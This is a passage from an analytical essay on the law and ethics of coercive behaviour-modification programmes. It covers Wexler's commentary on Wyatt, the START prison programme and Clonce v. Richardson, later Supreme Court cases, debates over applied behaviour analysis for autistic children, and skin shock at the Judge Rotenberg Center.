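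Ayllon also wrote that staff should not take away belongings or privileges that patients already had, even ones the law did not require, and then offer them back as rewards. This adds what patients had before the programme began to Wexler's baseline of what they had a legal right to. The blended dinner fails Ayllon's test wherever patients had been eating ordinary meals for free, because unblended food would only restore what they had lost. In the therapist's ward, patients already paid for meals, so the case against the blended dinner has to rest on what they were entitled to.

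### Whether patients need the pressure

Many behaviour therapists thought the ruling would hurt the patients it was supposed to protect. They argued that the most withdrawn patients would work only for basic things such as food, beds and privacy. If these patients didn't have to earn them, they would have no motive to learn, and would keep their rights but stay in the back wards and never get better. Some therapists also resented judges who, they said, were prohibiting accepted treatments without knowing any psychology.

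The complaint about expertise was weak. Johnson had heard from prominent specialists, and the American Psychological Association had taken part in the case and agreed to most of the rights he recognised. Wexler wondered why the association had accepted a position so damaging to behaviour therapy in hospitals. He could only guess that it had not noticed the implications, because Alabama had no token economy, or that its leaders were still too Freudian to mind.

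Wexler conceded that the law might have to change if therapists could prove that nothing less restrictive would motivate patients, but he doubted that they could. Hospitals had copied the method for alcoholics, prisoners and juvenile delinquents, who clearly cared about more than food and sleep. Even with long-stay psychotic patients, traditional token economies seemed no better at getting people out of hospital than Fairweather's small groups, which provided free food and beds. Wexler cautioned, however, that Fairweather sometimes cut the money and passes of a whole group at once, a kind of collective punishment that ordinary token economies avoided.

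Wexler also argued that therapists had never needed to look hard for other rewards while they could control patients' meals. This is persuasive for patients in general, but less so for the eight unresponsive women at Anna. A reward such as a kitten might have motivated them where a film did not, but nobody had shown that it would. For such patients, the main justification for the rule has to be that they are owed meals whether or not they improve.

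Another proposal was to let patients give up their rights voluntarily. A patient who wanted to change but doubted her willpower could agree in advance to earn her meals. Wexler (1975) thought this would rarely work. The apathetic patients whom therapists wanted to motivate with basic rewards were the least likely to volunteer for a strenuous programme. Those who did volunteer would withdraw their consent once they were hungry and had no tokens. A federal appeals court had recently required hospitals to let patients withdraw consent to a drug that induced vomiting at any time. If the same rule applied to meals, the tokens would lose most of their effect. If hospitals could hold patients to their original agreement, Wexler feared that administrators would abuse the exception.

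Informed consent conflicts with making a patient earn her food. The right to withdraw consent protects her most when she is hungry and wants to leave the programme, but that is also when the programme depends on her being unable to leave.

If patients could not make their own decisions, someone else would have to waive their rights for them, and Wexler thought it would be hard to argue that losing a bare minimum was in anyone's best interest. He also noted that legislatures might make the basic goods absolute rights, which hospitals could not then use as rewards, even for treatment.

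### What remains of the ruling

The state appealed, and in 1974 a federal appeals court upheld the constitutional right to treatment. The Supreme Court never reviewed *Wyatt*, but it addressed related questions in 1982 in *Youngberg v. Romeo*. Nicholas Romeo, a man with a profound intellectual disability, had suffered dozens of injuries in a Pennsylvania institution. The Court held that people in his position had constitutional rights to reasonable safety, to freedom from unreasonable physical restraint, and to whatever training was reasonably required to protect those two interests. It also told judges to presume that a qualified professional's decision was valid unless it departed substantially from accepted professional standards.

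This set of rights is narrower than Johnson's and gives staff more discretion. A hospital that sold walks or film shows for tokens could try to defend the practice as professional judgement. Food is different because Pennsylvania conceded that it owed Romeo adequate food, shelter, clothing and medical care. The Court therefore did not have to decide the point, but nothing in its decision suggests that a state may make residents earn their meals.

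The more specific protections now come mostly from statutes and regulations, as Wexler expected. California, where Patton is, gives psychiatric patients rights that include wearing their own clothes and seeing visitors every day. Its regulations allow staff to suspend these rights for good cause, such as a risk of injury, but not to treat them as privileges that patients must earn.

A 1986 settlement kept Johnson's standards in force and committed Alabama to moving more people out of its institutions. The case ended in 2004. Tucker reports that Bryce and Searcy together held 9,019 people at their peak in 1964, and that the state's mental health institutions held about 504 in 2021. In the United States, many people who would once have lived in such places now live in small group homes or other community housing. Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or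 disabilities, pays for much of it.

Federal Medicaid rules issued in 2014 go further on food than Johnson did. In homes that a care provider owns or controls, residents must have access to food at any time, privacy in their rooms and visitors when they choose. A provider who wants to limit a resident's access to food must identify a specific need, show that gentler methods have failed, get the resident's informed consent, set a date for review and ensure that the limit does no harm. A provider might meet these conditions for someone with Prader-Willi syndrome, a genetic disorder that can cause constant and dangerous overeating, but would find it much harder to justify locking away biscuits so that a resident has to fold towels to get one.

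## The START prison programme and Clonce v. Richardson

In 1974, Wexler knew of only one lawsuit against a reward programme. It concerned START (Special Treatment and Rehabilitative Training), which the US Bureau of Prisons ran from September 1972 to March 1974 at its Medical Center for Federal Prisoners in Springfield, Missouri. START took men whom other federal prisons had segregated from other prisoners for repeated violence or rule-breaking. Norman Carlson, the bureau's director, described 19 of them at a hearing published as the House Judiciary Committee's *Behavior Modification Programs in the Federal Bureau of Prisons* (1974). They had an average of 21 disciplinary reports each and had spent about half their time in prison in segregation. Six had received new sentences for murders in prison.

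Several of the men sued, and Judge John Oliver of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri decided their cases together in *Clonce v. Richardson* (1974). Both sides agreed on 29 facts. Oliver found that START aimed to get men to behave well enough for the open part of an ordinary prison, which is a lower aim than preparing them for life outside.

### Working up from the first level

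A prisoner began on an orientation level with few privileges and earned more by moving up through eight further levels. *Behavior Modification Programs* (1975), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the auditing agency of Congress, gives the final version of the rules. Every day, staff marked each man acceptable or unacceptable in 12 areas, from hygiene to work. After a week of orientation, he needed 20 good days to leave level one, 25 to leave level two, and 30 to leave each of the next five. The upper levels also required long runs of good days, such as 20 in a row within the last 25. The quickest route took 195 good days after orientation, or more than six months.

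| | Ordinary segregation | START, first level | START, top levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Books and magazines in circulation | A Bible and a hometown newspaper | Educational, political and other material |
| Showers | At least two a week | At most two a week | Daily |
| Recreation | At least two hours a week | At most two hours a week | Four and a half hours each evening |
| Television | None | None | In the evenings |
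| Monitoring | Not continuous | Continuous, including speech | Continuous, including speech |
| Lost time off the sentence | Sometimes restored | Not restored | Staff recommended restoring all of it on completion |

Unlike Patton, START did not make anyone earn meals or a bed. The men ate food from the same kitchen as everyone else at Springfield and could have visitors on the same terms as prisoners in the open population. The first level was harsh in other ways, with reading rules that excluded *Ebony*, *Jet*, the newspaper *Muhammad Speaks*, Marxist writings and books on the rights of Chicanos. Muslim prisoners could not consult a Muslim spiritual leader on any level, though a Catholic or Protestant chaplain would visit on request.

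The last row of the table may have mattered most to the men. Federal prisoners could earn time off their sentences for good behaviour and lose it for misconduct. A man who finished START could get that time back and go home sooner.

A man who refused to take part stayed on the first level. GAO's investigators found one such man, who left his cell for two hours of recreation a week and for a few minutes to collect his meals. After a year, staff would recommend his removal from the programme. Staff also covered the door windows of some cells for up to six weeks to stop the men inside from disturbing others.

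The staff did not control every consequence that mattered. The unit was too small to house the levels separately, so men on the lower levels shouted abuse at those above them and urged them to fight the programme. Staff also could not always deliver the final reward, transfer out of the unit, because wardens elsewhere could refuse to accept a man who had completed START. Some men had to stay for long periods after meeting every requirement.

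### Seven completions or ten

According to Oliver, the bureau considered 99 men and judged 26 suitable. Nineteen took part and seven completed the programme. Carlson told Congress that ten of the 19 had completed it. GAO counted 23 men and found that the bureau had reached ten completions by including three men who were still in START when it closed, because they had reached the upper levels. The difference between 19 and 23 probably comes from four men whom the bureau sent to START and then removed because they did not meet its criteria.

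By August 1974, according to START's former manager, six of the ten had adjusted acceptably and four were back in long-term segregation. That is a respectable result for men who had failed to respond to almost everything else, but the bureau had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how many would have adjusted without the programme. Carlson pointed out that most of the men referred to START but not selected were still in segregation, but they are a poor comparison because the bureau had turned them down for not fitting the programme.

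The bureau closed START while the lawsuit was under way. It had expected the programme to hold 30 to 35 men at a time, but there were never more than 18. GAO put the cost at about $46 per man per day, compared with $21 for the Medical Center as a whole.

### A hearing before transfer

Lawyers for the two sides had jointly chosen three experts to inspect START: Harold Cohen, William DeRisi and Nathan Azrin, who had helped to set up the token economy at Anna. One was generally favourable to START's techniques and results, and another was generally unfavourable. The third approved of the design of such programmes but firmly believed that they should all be voluntary. Oliver did not say which expert held which view, and START closed before anyone could cross-examine them.

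The third expert's position is the most useful of the three because it separates the question of whether a system of levels works from whether staff may put a man into it against his will. START was involuntary. The bureau did not tell men it was considering them for the programme, and it gave them no hearing and no way to object.

After the closure, the bureau asked Oliver to dismiss the whole case. He declined, because Carlson had just told Congress that the bureau would keep using behaviour modification with positive rewards, so the dispute was likely to recur. In July 1974 he ruled that moving a man into START was a major change in the conditions of his confinement, even if he came from segregation. The Constitution therefore entitled him at least to the kind of hearing the Supreme Court had required a month earlier in *Wolff v. McDonnell*, a case about prison discipline. When the bureau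 rewrote its disciplinary rules to comply with *Wolff*, it included a prisoner's right to answer the charges, call witnesses and present documents.

The bureau had described START as treatment. Oliver held that this made no difference, because what counted was how much the prisoner's conditions actually changed. He pointed to the reading rules, the limits on worship, the constant monitoring and the way START handed out privileges. To get back the ordinary privileges of prison life, a man in START had to take part in an intensive programme of work, treatment and education to the staff's satisfaction, which nobody could lawfully require of a man in segregation.

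A hearing could have prevented some mistakes. START's criteria excluded overtly psychotic men, but GAO lists two men whom staff removed as psychotic, one after three months and the other after six. A man who did fit the criteria would have gained less, because his prison could still have sent him to START after a fair hearing.

Oliver dismissed the prisoners' larger questions as moot, because START had closed and a future programme would differ in its details. They had asked whether a man could withdraw from START at any time without a penalty, and whether the programme violated their freedom of religion and speech, their privacy, their protection from unreasonable searches, or the ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Oliver did remark that a prisoner "may not have a constitutional right to prevent such experimentation". *Clonce* is therefore a ruling on how a prison may place someone in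 a reward programme, and it neither approves nor forbids what START did to the men once they were there.

### Complaints as proof of a good reinforcer

Before START closed, the men held in it complained in court that it had taken away their rights. The government replied, in a brief from one of the cases that Wexler quotes, that staff had to reduce whatever privileges the men had on arrival because they would otherwise have nothing to offer as incentives. It then treated the lawsuit as evidence that staff had chosen the right privileges to withhold: "if Petitioners complain of their loss, then these privileges must be incentives".

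Wexler conceded that this might make some psychological sense but called it a legal "Catch 22". A prisoner who objects to losing a right shows that he values it, and that becomes the reason for withholding it.

Wexler's objection is sound, because the government's argument would justify withholding almost anything. A patient at Patton who complained about missing lunch would have shown that lunch was a good incentive, but not whether the hospital owed it to her. The government's argument is also psychologically weaker than Wexler allowed, because a man can badly want his books back and still refuse to cooperate. Oliver's count included four men who were resisting the programme.

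The government also argued that the men had lost nothing that required a hearing, since they came from segregation and START's first level was much the same. This is hard to reconcile with its brief, because if staff had to reduce the men's privileges to create incentives, the men did lose something when they arrived.

### Consent that a prisoner can take back

The ruling on withdrawing consent that Wexler cited came from Iowa the year before *Clonce* and concerned a much harsher method than START's. In *Knecht v. Gillman* (1973), the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for a region including Iowa and Missouri, considered the use of apomorphine, a drug that causes vomiting, as an aversive at a state institution for prisoners and other people with psychological disorders. A doctor at the institution testified that staff could inject it for not getting up, swearing, lying, talking or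 giving away cigarettes against orders. A nurse gave the injection, sometimes on another inmate's word, without a doctor's approval. Vomiting began within about fifteen minutes and lasted between fifteen minutes and an hour.

The evidence that this worked was weak. The institution's own doctor estimated its success rate at 50% to 60%, but a university expert said that even its supporters claimed only 20% to 50%. The expert considered it worse than a controlled beating, because the person giving the injection could not stop its effects. Staff had injected a few men without written consent and did not let those who had consented withdraw.

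The court held that calling the injections treatment did not exempt them from the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Making someone vomit for a minor breach of the rules was cruel and unusual unless he had knowingly agreed to it. The court did not prohibit the drug altogether, but set conditions:

- The man had to consent in writing, after a description of the purpose, risks and effects, and a doctor had to certify that he understood.
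- He could withdraw at any time. If he told any member of staff that he wanted to, they had to give him a form to sign at once.
- A doctor had to authorise each injection, relying on what professional staff had seen for themselves and not on other inmates' reports.

The right to withdraw is the strongest of these protections, but the court did not say what a prison could do to an inmate who refused or withdrew. If staff could move him to a worse cell for refusing, his signature would be weak evidence that he had consented freely.

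*Knecht* also concerned a physical aversive that staff imposed, and it did not establish a right to leave a programme based on privileges. When the START prisoners asked for such a right, Oliver found the question moot. A withdrawal form would not have been enough to free a man from START anyway, because he would have stayed on the first level if he stopped taking part.

### Sandin and the ordinary hardships of prison

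Later Supreme Court decisions gave prisons more discretion. *Meachum v. Fano* (1976) held that the Constitution does not by itself require a hearing before a state moves a prisoner to a harsher prison. *Sandin v. Conner* (1995) went further. DeMont Conner, a prisoner in Hawaii, had spent 30 days in segregation after a disciplinary hearing at which officials refused to let him call witnesses. The Court held, by five votes to four, that he had no constitutional right to call them, because the punishment had not deprived him of any liberty that the Constitution protects.

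Under *Sandin*, a state's rules generally give a prisoner a right to a hearing only if a restriction imposes "atypical and significant hardship" compared with ordinary prison life. Conner's segregation did not qualify because conditions there were almost the same as for prisoners segregated for other reasons, and even prisoners in the general population spent 12 to 16 hours a day locked in their cells. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, arguing that disciplinary segregation also carries a stigma and damages a prisoner's chance of parole. She added that the majority had given no example of a hardship that would meet its test.

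*Sandin* weakens *Clonce* considerably. Oliver had relied on a footnote in *Wolff* that treated solitary confinement as a major change requiring a hearing. The majority in *Sandin* dismissed that footnote as a passing remark on a question the Court had never decided. A prison starting a programme like START today could argue that moving a man between locked units is an ordinary part of prison life.

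The prison could lose. *Sandin* left in place earlier rulings that protect prisoners from being transferred to a mental hospital or given psychiatric drugs against their will. The men could argue that START was closer to those cases than to ordinary segregation, since Oliver had found that its procedures were designed to "change a man's mind". The Court also noted that prisoners could still bring claims about religion, speech and cruel punishment, which would cover some of START's restrictions. In *Wilkinson v. Austin*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2005) held that assignment to Ohio's "supermax" prison met the test because it was an atypical and significant hardship by any plausible comparison.

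### McKune and the loss of earned privileges

*McKune v. Lile* (2002) concerned a system of levels much like START's. Robert Lile was in prison in Kansas for rape, and had testified at his trial that the victim consented. A few years before his expected release, officials ordered him into a treatment programme for sex offenders. The programme required him to admit the crime and list all his past sexual activity, including any other crimes, with no guarantee that prosecutors would not use his statements. If he refused, he would drop from Level III to Level I.

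At Level I, Lile could earn 60 cents a day, while some Level III prisoners earned the minimum wage. His limit at the prison shop would fall from $140 to $20 per pay period. He would lose his television, have fewer visits, and move from a two-person cell to a four-person cell in a maximum-security unit. He argued that these losses would force him to incriminate himself, which the Fifth Amendment forbids.

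He lost by five votes to four, but the five did not agree on why. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four of them, called the privileges minimal incentives and said prisons must be able to grant and remove them. He also rejected measuring the change against a baseline, which he called "illusory". Suppose chance puts one prisoner in medium security and another in maximum security. If the prison tells both that only participants may live in medium security, the first faces a penalty and the second is offered a reward, although both have the same choice.

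This is a good argument against treating a prisoner's first placement as something he is owed, but it is weaker in Lile's case. As Justice John Paul Stevens pointed out in dissent, Lile had begun in maximum security, reached medium security after six years of good behaviour and stayed there for five more. Kansas was threatening to take away privileges he had earned, a penalty it also used for theft, riot and assault. He also could not have worked his way back up through good behaviour alone.

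Justice Sandra Day O'Connor cast the fifth vote. She agreed with the dissenters that Lile faced a burden, not just the denial of a benefit, and that compulsion was broader than the hardship test in *Sandin*. But she thought the burden too minor to compel a confession, because the prison would still meet his basic needs and let him see his family, his lawyer and clergy. Only four justices therefore accepted that the baseline was illusory. Because the deciding vote depended on how much Lile stood to lose, a harsher penalty for refusing treatment could still be unconstitutional.

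START might have been such a case, because a man who stayed on its first level could not earn back time off his sentence that he had lost, while Lile's refusal did not affect his release date. But *McKune* concerned only self-incrimination, and START did not require confessions.

Stevens thought Kansas could have made its programme voluntary, as the third expert had urged for programmes like START. The Bureau of Prisons already ran its own sex offender treatment this way, moving volunteers to a more desirable prison and taking nothing away from men who never volunteered. Stevens also cited a 1988 study of child molesters in which those who felt more pressure to enter treatment were more likely to drop out. Kennedy replied that few prisoners would have a reason to confess and accept counselling if those who refused treatment kept the same privileges.

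## Applied behaviour analysis with autistic people

Applied behaviour analysis (ABA) is the use of operant conditioning to change behaviour in everyday life. Most of its practitioners, called behaviour analysts, work with autistic people, especially young children. Autism is a lifelong developmental condition that affects how people communicate, how they react to sounds, touch and other sensations, and how much they depend on routine. Robert Lile could refuse the treatment programme in Kansas and accept the consequences, but a three-year-old cannot make that sort of decision, so parents make it. ABA is one of the most common therapies for autistic children in the United States, where every state requires at least some health insurers to pay for autism treatment, but many autistic adults want ABA stopped.

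### Lovaas and the first programmes

Ivar Lovaas, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, began working with autistic children in the early 1960s, when many doctors blamed autism on cold mothers and sent severely affected children to institutions. Lovaas thought the children could learn if someone broke speech and play into small enough steps and rewarded each one. He used food and affection as rewards, and he also used pain. In *Building Social Behavior in Autistic Children by Use of Electric Shock* (1965), Lovaas, Schaeffer and Simmons put five-year-old twins in a room with an electrified floor. The shock stopped when a child went to an adult, and the twins learned to do so. This was negative reinforcement, and it clearly meets the working definition of coercive conditioning, because the children were already entitled to a floor that did not hurt them.

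By the 1970s Lovaas was treating children under four at home, for about 40 hours a week over two years or more. Student therapists and parents taught the children. They mostly ignored or interrupted unwanted behaviour, but as a last resort they shouted "no" or slapped the child's thigh. Lovaas reported that the children improved only slightly and unsteadily until the therapists added these aversives.

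### How a session works

In the classic format, discrete trial teaching, the therapist sits facing the child and gives a short instruction, such as "touch the cup". If the child does nothing for a few seconds, the therapist prompts, perhaps by pointing at the cup or moving the child's hand to it. When the child responds correctly, the therapist immediately gives a reinforcer, such as a piece of biscuit, some bubbles or half a minute with a toy. The therapist notes the result, pauses and starts again. Over many trials, the therapist gradually withdraws the prompts, adds a spoon and a shoe so that the child has to tell the objects apart, and gives rewards less often.

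The therapist finds a reinforcer by putting out several toys or snacks and watching which the child picks. Some therapists then keep the favourite out of reach between trials, and ask parents to put it away at home too, so that the child still wants it.

Many current programmes do more of their teaching during play. When a child reaches for a toy car, the therapist holds it and says "car", and the child gets it for any attempt at the word. The reward is what the child was already asking for, so the child also learns what the word is useful for. The therapist still controls the car, and the child still has to attempt the word to get it.

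The treatment of dangerous behaviour has changed more. In *Toward a Functional Analysis of Self-Injury* (1982), Brian Iwata and colleagues watched nine children and young people with developmental disabilities in several arranged situations. Some hurt themselves mostly when it brought attention, others when it ended a task, and others when they were alone with nothing to do. A therapist who knows which of these applies can change the situation or teach the child another way to get the same result. In 1985, Edward Carr and Mark Durand taught four children phrases that got them help or attention, and the children misbehaved less. A child who hits their head to end a lesson may not need to be punished to make them stop if they have an easier, less painful way to ask for the lesson to end.

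### What the critics object to

Critics of ABA object that it trains obedience. A child who spends years earning rewards for doing what an adult says, and whose attempts to get away fail, may learn that their discomfort does not count. Critics fear such a child will be less able to refuse an abuser. *Ethical Concerns with Applied Behavior Analysis for Autism Spectrum "Disorder"* (2020), by the philosophers Daniel Wilkenfeld and Allison McCarthy, adds that conditioning can bypass a child's reasons and change what the child wants, so the child's later contentment is poor evidence that the treatment was justified.

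A second concern is which behaviours therapists choose to change. Many autistic people flap their hands, rock or repeat sounds, which they call stimming. Many say it calms them or helps them cope with noise, but therapists have often treated it as a symptom to remove. In the 2011 essay *Quiet Hands*, Julia Bascom, an autistic writer who later led the Autistic Self Advocacy Network, described how adults held her hands down and taught her that moving them was wrong, though the movements put nobody at risk.

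Lovaas's own record makes this objection hard to dismiss. In 1974 he and George Rekers published a study of a boy not yet five whom they trained to behave in a more masculine way. At home his parents gave him blue tokens for approved behaviour, which he could exchange for sweets, and red tokens for feminine behaviour, which led to lost rewards or a spanking. The procedure changed the boy's behaviour. The journal published an expression of concern about the study in 2020. The same techniques will reduce flapping, doll play or head-banging, and a therapist cannot learn from the techniques which of these is a problem.

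The third objection is to using objects a child loves as rewards. Autistic children often have an intense attachment to a particular thing, such as a train, a string or a set of maps, and therapists have good technical reasons to use it. Marjorie Charlop, Patricia Kurtz and Fran Casey found in 1990 that autistic children generally worked better for a brief chance to stim or handle a favourite object than for food. This is the Premack principle again, with the same weakness it had at Anna. If the child's own train used to be available all day, the therapist has to take it away before it can become a reward, which Ayllon later said hospital staff should not do with patients' belongings. Therapists can avoid this by bringing a new train for the session.

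### The reply

Defenders of ABA argue that it can give some autistic children more freedom by teaching them skills they lack. A child who cannot ask for water, say that a tooth hurts or stay out of the road already has severely limited freedom, and learning those skills removes some of those limits. Some children bite through their own skin or hit their eyes until they damage their sight. Defenders argue that if a therapist doesn't intervene, out of respect for the child's choices, the child will have fewer choices later.

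Ron Van Houten and colleagues argued in *The Right to Effective Behavioral Treatment* (1988) that clients are entitled to the most effective procedures available, a pleasant setting, training in useful skills and treatment aimed at their own welfare. They considered it unacceptable to use a restrictive procedure without need, and equally unacceptable to spend months on a gentle method when the evidence favoured a stronger one, because a child could lose an eye in the meantime.

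Justin Leaf and colleagues, in *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention* (2022), defend the field but accept that some of the criticism deserves a response. Many complaints describe methods that good practitioners have given up, such as slapping, or bad practice that the field's principles condemn. Defenders also point out that most published critics can speak or write, and may not represent autistic people who need constant care. Critics answer that some of them could not speak as children, and that parents and therapists are not obviously better placed to know what a session feels like.

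The argument that autistic people have a right to effective treatment is strong when a child bangs their head or cannot tell anyone about a toothache, but weak for eye contact and hand-flapping, because it presupposes that something needs treating. It also does little to settle what may be withheld from a child as part of teaching, since a child may have a claim both to be taught to talk and to keep a toy train while learning.

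### Studies of benefit

In *Behavioral Treatment and Normal Educational and Intellectual Functioning in Young Autistic Children* (1987), Lovaas reported that nine of the 19 children in his intensive programme went on to pass an ordinary first-grade class and score in the normal range on IQ tests, compared with one of 40 children in two comparison groups. The result made ABA famous, but Lovaas had assigned children according to whether enough therapists were available, not at random. A place in an ordinary class also depends partly on what schools and parents will accept. The programme had included slaps, so its success could not simply be credited to the gentler methods that replaced them.

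A randomised trial by Tristram Smith, Annette Groen and Jacqueline Wynn in 2000 provided better evidence than earlier work, but found a smaller effect. Of the 28 children, 15 received about 25 hours a week of similar treatment in the first year, and the parents of the other 13 received training. At follow-up, the intensive group's average IQ was about 16 points higher, but the groups did not differ reliably in everyday skills or problem behaviour.

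In 2018, Brian Reichow and colleagues combined the five best comparisons for the Cochrane Collaboration, which publishes reviews of medical evidence. The studies covered 219 children, and only the Smith trial was randomised. Children in intensive programmes gained about 15 more IQ points than children in the comparison groups, and about ten more points on a scale of everyday skills, but the reviewers had low confidence in both figures. Sitting still and following an adult's instructions help a small child score well on an IQ test. These programmes teach both skills directly, so part of the IQ gain may come from better test-taking.

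The case for long hours of teaching at a table is weaker still. Sally Rogers and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 87 autistic toddlers to 15 or 25 hours a week of either discrete trial teaching or a play-based programme. After a year, neither the number of hours nor the type of programme made an overall difference. Micheal Sandbank and colleagues (2024) pooled 144 studies of early autism therapies of all kinds and found no reliable link between the amount of therapy and the benefit.

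Most evidence about single skills comes from experiments on a few children each, using the same on-and-off design as Ayllon and Azrin. Hundreds of these experiments show that ABA can teach a particular word or reduce a particular child's self-injury. Researchers seldom follow the children for years or ask whether they were glad of the treatment.

### Studies of harm

Henny Kupferstein's *Evidence of Increased PTSD Symptoms in Autistics Exposed to Applied Behavior Analysis* (2018) is the best-known study of harm. In its online survey of 460 autistic adults and parents or carers of autistic children, 46% of those who had been through ABA met the study's threshold for post-traumatic stress disorder, and they were 86% more likely to meet it than those who had not. Leaf and colleagues replied the same year that the questions were leading, that people with bad experiences were more likely to respond,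 and that carers had answered for the children. Children who are already more distressed may also be more likely to be sent for ABA. Because of these flaws, the survey cannot show that ABA caused the symptoms or how common they are.

Owen McGill and Anna Robinson (2021) interviewed ten autistic adults who had received ABA as children and who described lasting harm, including a sense that they had learned to hide who they were. The interviews do not show how common such harm is. In a separate survey that included 164 autistic adults, Sarah Cassidy and colleagues (2018) found that those who did more to disguise their autism scored higher on a measure of suicide risk. The researchers did not ask whether therapy had taught them to disguise it.

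Trials could have shown more about whether ABA causes harm, but most did not look for it. Kristen Bottema-Beutel and colleagues (2021) checked 150 reports on therapies for young autistic children, many of them behavioural, and found that 139 did not mention adverse events. A drug trial that recorded only whether patients improved would not be accepted as evidence that the drug was safe. The studies of harm are too weak to support the claim that ABA usually traumatises children, but the studies of its benefits cannot rule this out.

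### What the profession's code requires

The Behavior Analyst Certification Board (BACB), a private American body, certifies behaviour analysts and can discipline them. Under its current ethics code, which took effect in January 2022, analysts must involve clients in choosing goals, give priority to positive reinforcement, and design programmes to minimise the risk of harm.

The code allows restrictive or punishing procedures only when less intrusive methods have demonstrably failed or when the client's treatment team judges that not using them would be more dangerous. Analysts must complete any required review, keep measuring the results and stop if the procedure does not work. These rules resemble the order for Partlow in *Wyatt*, but Johnson listed what staff could do and to whom, while the code leaves most of that to the analyst and the team.

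The 2022 code is vaguer about rewards than the previous one. Under the previous code, analysts had to minimise reinforcers that needed "excessive motivating operations", meaning severe deprivation. The 2022 code has only a general duty to minimise harm when choosing consequences. An analyst who asks parents to lock up a child's trains is using positive reinforcement, which the code prioritises, and might never consider whether locking them up is restrictive.

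The code also requires analysts to obtain a client's assent "when applicable". Assent is a person's continuing willingness to take part, shown in words or behaviour, and it matters most for people who cannot give legal consent. A child can withdraw assent at any point in a session, even though a parent has already signed a consent form. For a child who does not speak, the therapist and parents have to agree in advance on what counts as a refusal, such as pushing the cards away, turning towards the door or going limp.

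Assent can mean very little if training has produced it. A child who has learned over several months that leaving the table never works may stay there unwillingly. A child may also come back only because a toy train is there. Adithyan Rajaraman and colleagues tried to address this problem of rewards in *Minimizing Escalation by Treating Dangerous Problem Behavior Within an Enhanced Choice Model* (2022). Five children with dangerous behaviour could at any time practise skills for rewards, "hang out" with the same sorts of rewards for free, or leave altogether. They overwhelmingly chose to practise, and the dangerous behaviour stopped without anyone holding them down.

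At Anna, by contrast, patients stopped going to their jobs once they could get the tokens for free. This may be simply because mopping a ward is duller than a lesson with an attentive adult. Five children are too few to show that most would choose the lesson, but offering the rewards free elsewhere is a good test of any reward programme. If everyone then leaves, they were taking part because they couldn't get the rewards any other way.

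### A child walks away

A hypothetical five-year-old, Maya, is sorting picture cards by colour. After every five cards she gets a minute with a toy train that her therapist keeps on a shelf. She sorts three, gets up and goes to the window.

| The therapist's response | What Maya gets | What she may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Leads her back and guides her hands through the last two cards | No break until she finishes | Leaving does not work |
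| Lets her stay at the window but keeps the train on the shelf | A break without the train | The train depends on the cards |
| Shows her how to hand over a "break" card, and lets her go whenever she uses it | A break when she asks | Asking works as well as walking off |
| Lets her go and gives her the train | A break and the train | She can have both without sorting |

Behaviour analysts call the first response escape extinction. If Maya leaves because leaving ends the task, blocking her exit should make her leave less often. She may first cry, kick or drop to the floor, since behaviour often intensifies when it stops working. The therapist has to keep blocking her through this, because giving in would teach her that kicking works. This is the clearest case of coercion in the table, because Maya cannot get away from a therapist who is larger than she is, and only two cards are at stake.

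Keeping the train on the shelf is milder, and whether it is fair depends on whose train it is. Maya loses nothing by turning down the offer if the train belongs to the therapist, but if it came from her bedroom that morning, she has to earn back her own toy.

The break card gives her a way to refuse that adults will recognise outside the session, which may be more useful to her than knowing her colours. Therapists often ask later for one more colour card before the break, then two, until the break is another thing she has to earn rather than a way out. A therapist who lets her have both the break and the train loses some control but learns from what she does next. If she never comes back to the colour cards, they may be too hard, too easy or pointless, and the therapist should change the lesson.

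Not every task can be optional. If Maya were walking towards a road, or refusing an injection she needed, an adult would have to overrule her. But sorting cards by colour is not urgent, and neither is most of what happens in an ordinary session.

### Skin shock at the Judge Rotenberg Center

The Judge Rotenberg Educational Center in Canton, Massachusetts, houses and teaches children and adults with developmental disabilities or severe emotional problems. Matthew Israel, a former student of Skinner's, founded it in 1971 under another name. Some residents wear battery-powered electrodes on their skin, and staff use a remote control to shock them after behaviour listed in their plans. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Banned Devices; Proposal To Ban Electrical Stimulation Devices* (2024), the pain is meant to interrupt the behaviour at once, and over time the person is meant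 to associate the behaviour with the shock and stop.

*FDA May Finalize Ban On Shock Devices* (Disability Scoop, 2026) reports that officials at the centre say they use the devices with people for whom every other treatment has failed. This is the version of the argument from effective treatment that is hardest to answer. The FDA notice describes people who have injured themselves so badly that they broke bones or went blind from gouging their eyes. Parents of residents joined the centre in court to keep the shocks, and some fear a return to heavy sedation or constant restraint.

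The method appears to have spread well beyond such cases. In 2006 the New York State Education Department sent inspectors to the centre, because New York placed many students there. The inspectors reported that staff used shocks for nagging, swearing and untidiness, and that some students had to earn part of their food by avoiding listed behaviours. They warned that restricting food this way might endanger the students' growth and nutrition. The report does not establish what the centre does now, but if it was accurate, the centre was doing in 2006 what Johnson had forbidden Alabama's hospitals to do in 1972.

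Supervision failed too. In August 2007 a hoax caller posing as a supervisor told staff at one of the centre's homes to punish two residents for things they had supposedly done earlier. Staff gave one resident 77 shocks and the other 29, and no one on duty stopped it. The shocks came hours after the supposed behaviour, so they could not have taught either resident anything. In 2011 Massachusetts barred the method for anyone without an existing court-approved plan.

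There is little evidence that the shocks work. The FDA accepts that some people stop the behaviour immediately, but it found no good evidence of a lasting effect. The centre's own staff wrote or co-wrote four of the five new studies the FDA reviewed for the 2024 proposal, largely using patient records the agency had already examined. The harms the FDA lists include burns, depression, panic, post-traumatic stress disorder and learned helplessness, in which the person stops responding at all. It also found that trauma depends only loosely on the strength of the current. Trauma is more likely when people cannot control the shocks or live in fear of the next one, which applies to anyone whose shocks someone else controls remotely.

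The agency says that practitioners now identify what triggers the behaviour and build a supportive plan around it, sometimes with medication, and that this generally succeeds even in some of the most difficult cases. The centre's defenders would say that its residents are exceptions, but they have not produced a sound comparison to prove it. The profession has moved away from them, and in 2022 members of the Association for Behavior Analysis International, the field's main scientific society, voted to oppose contingent skin shock under any conditions.

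### The ban that has not arrived

In 1979 the FDA classed aversive conditioning devices as products that performance standards could make safe enough. An expert panel reconsidered this in 2014, and the agency proposed a ban in 2016 and issued it in March 2020. It had previously banned only artificial hair fibres and powdered medical gloves, according to FDA's *Medical Device Bans*. The centre promised to fight the ban. *FDA Bans Devices Used To Shock Those With Developmental Disabilities* (Disability Scoop, 2020) reported its complaint that officials had refused to visit or to meet the families.

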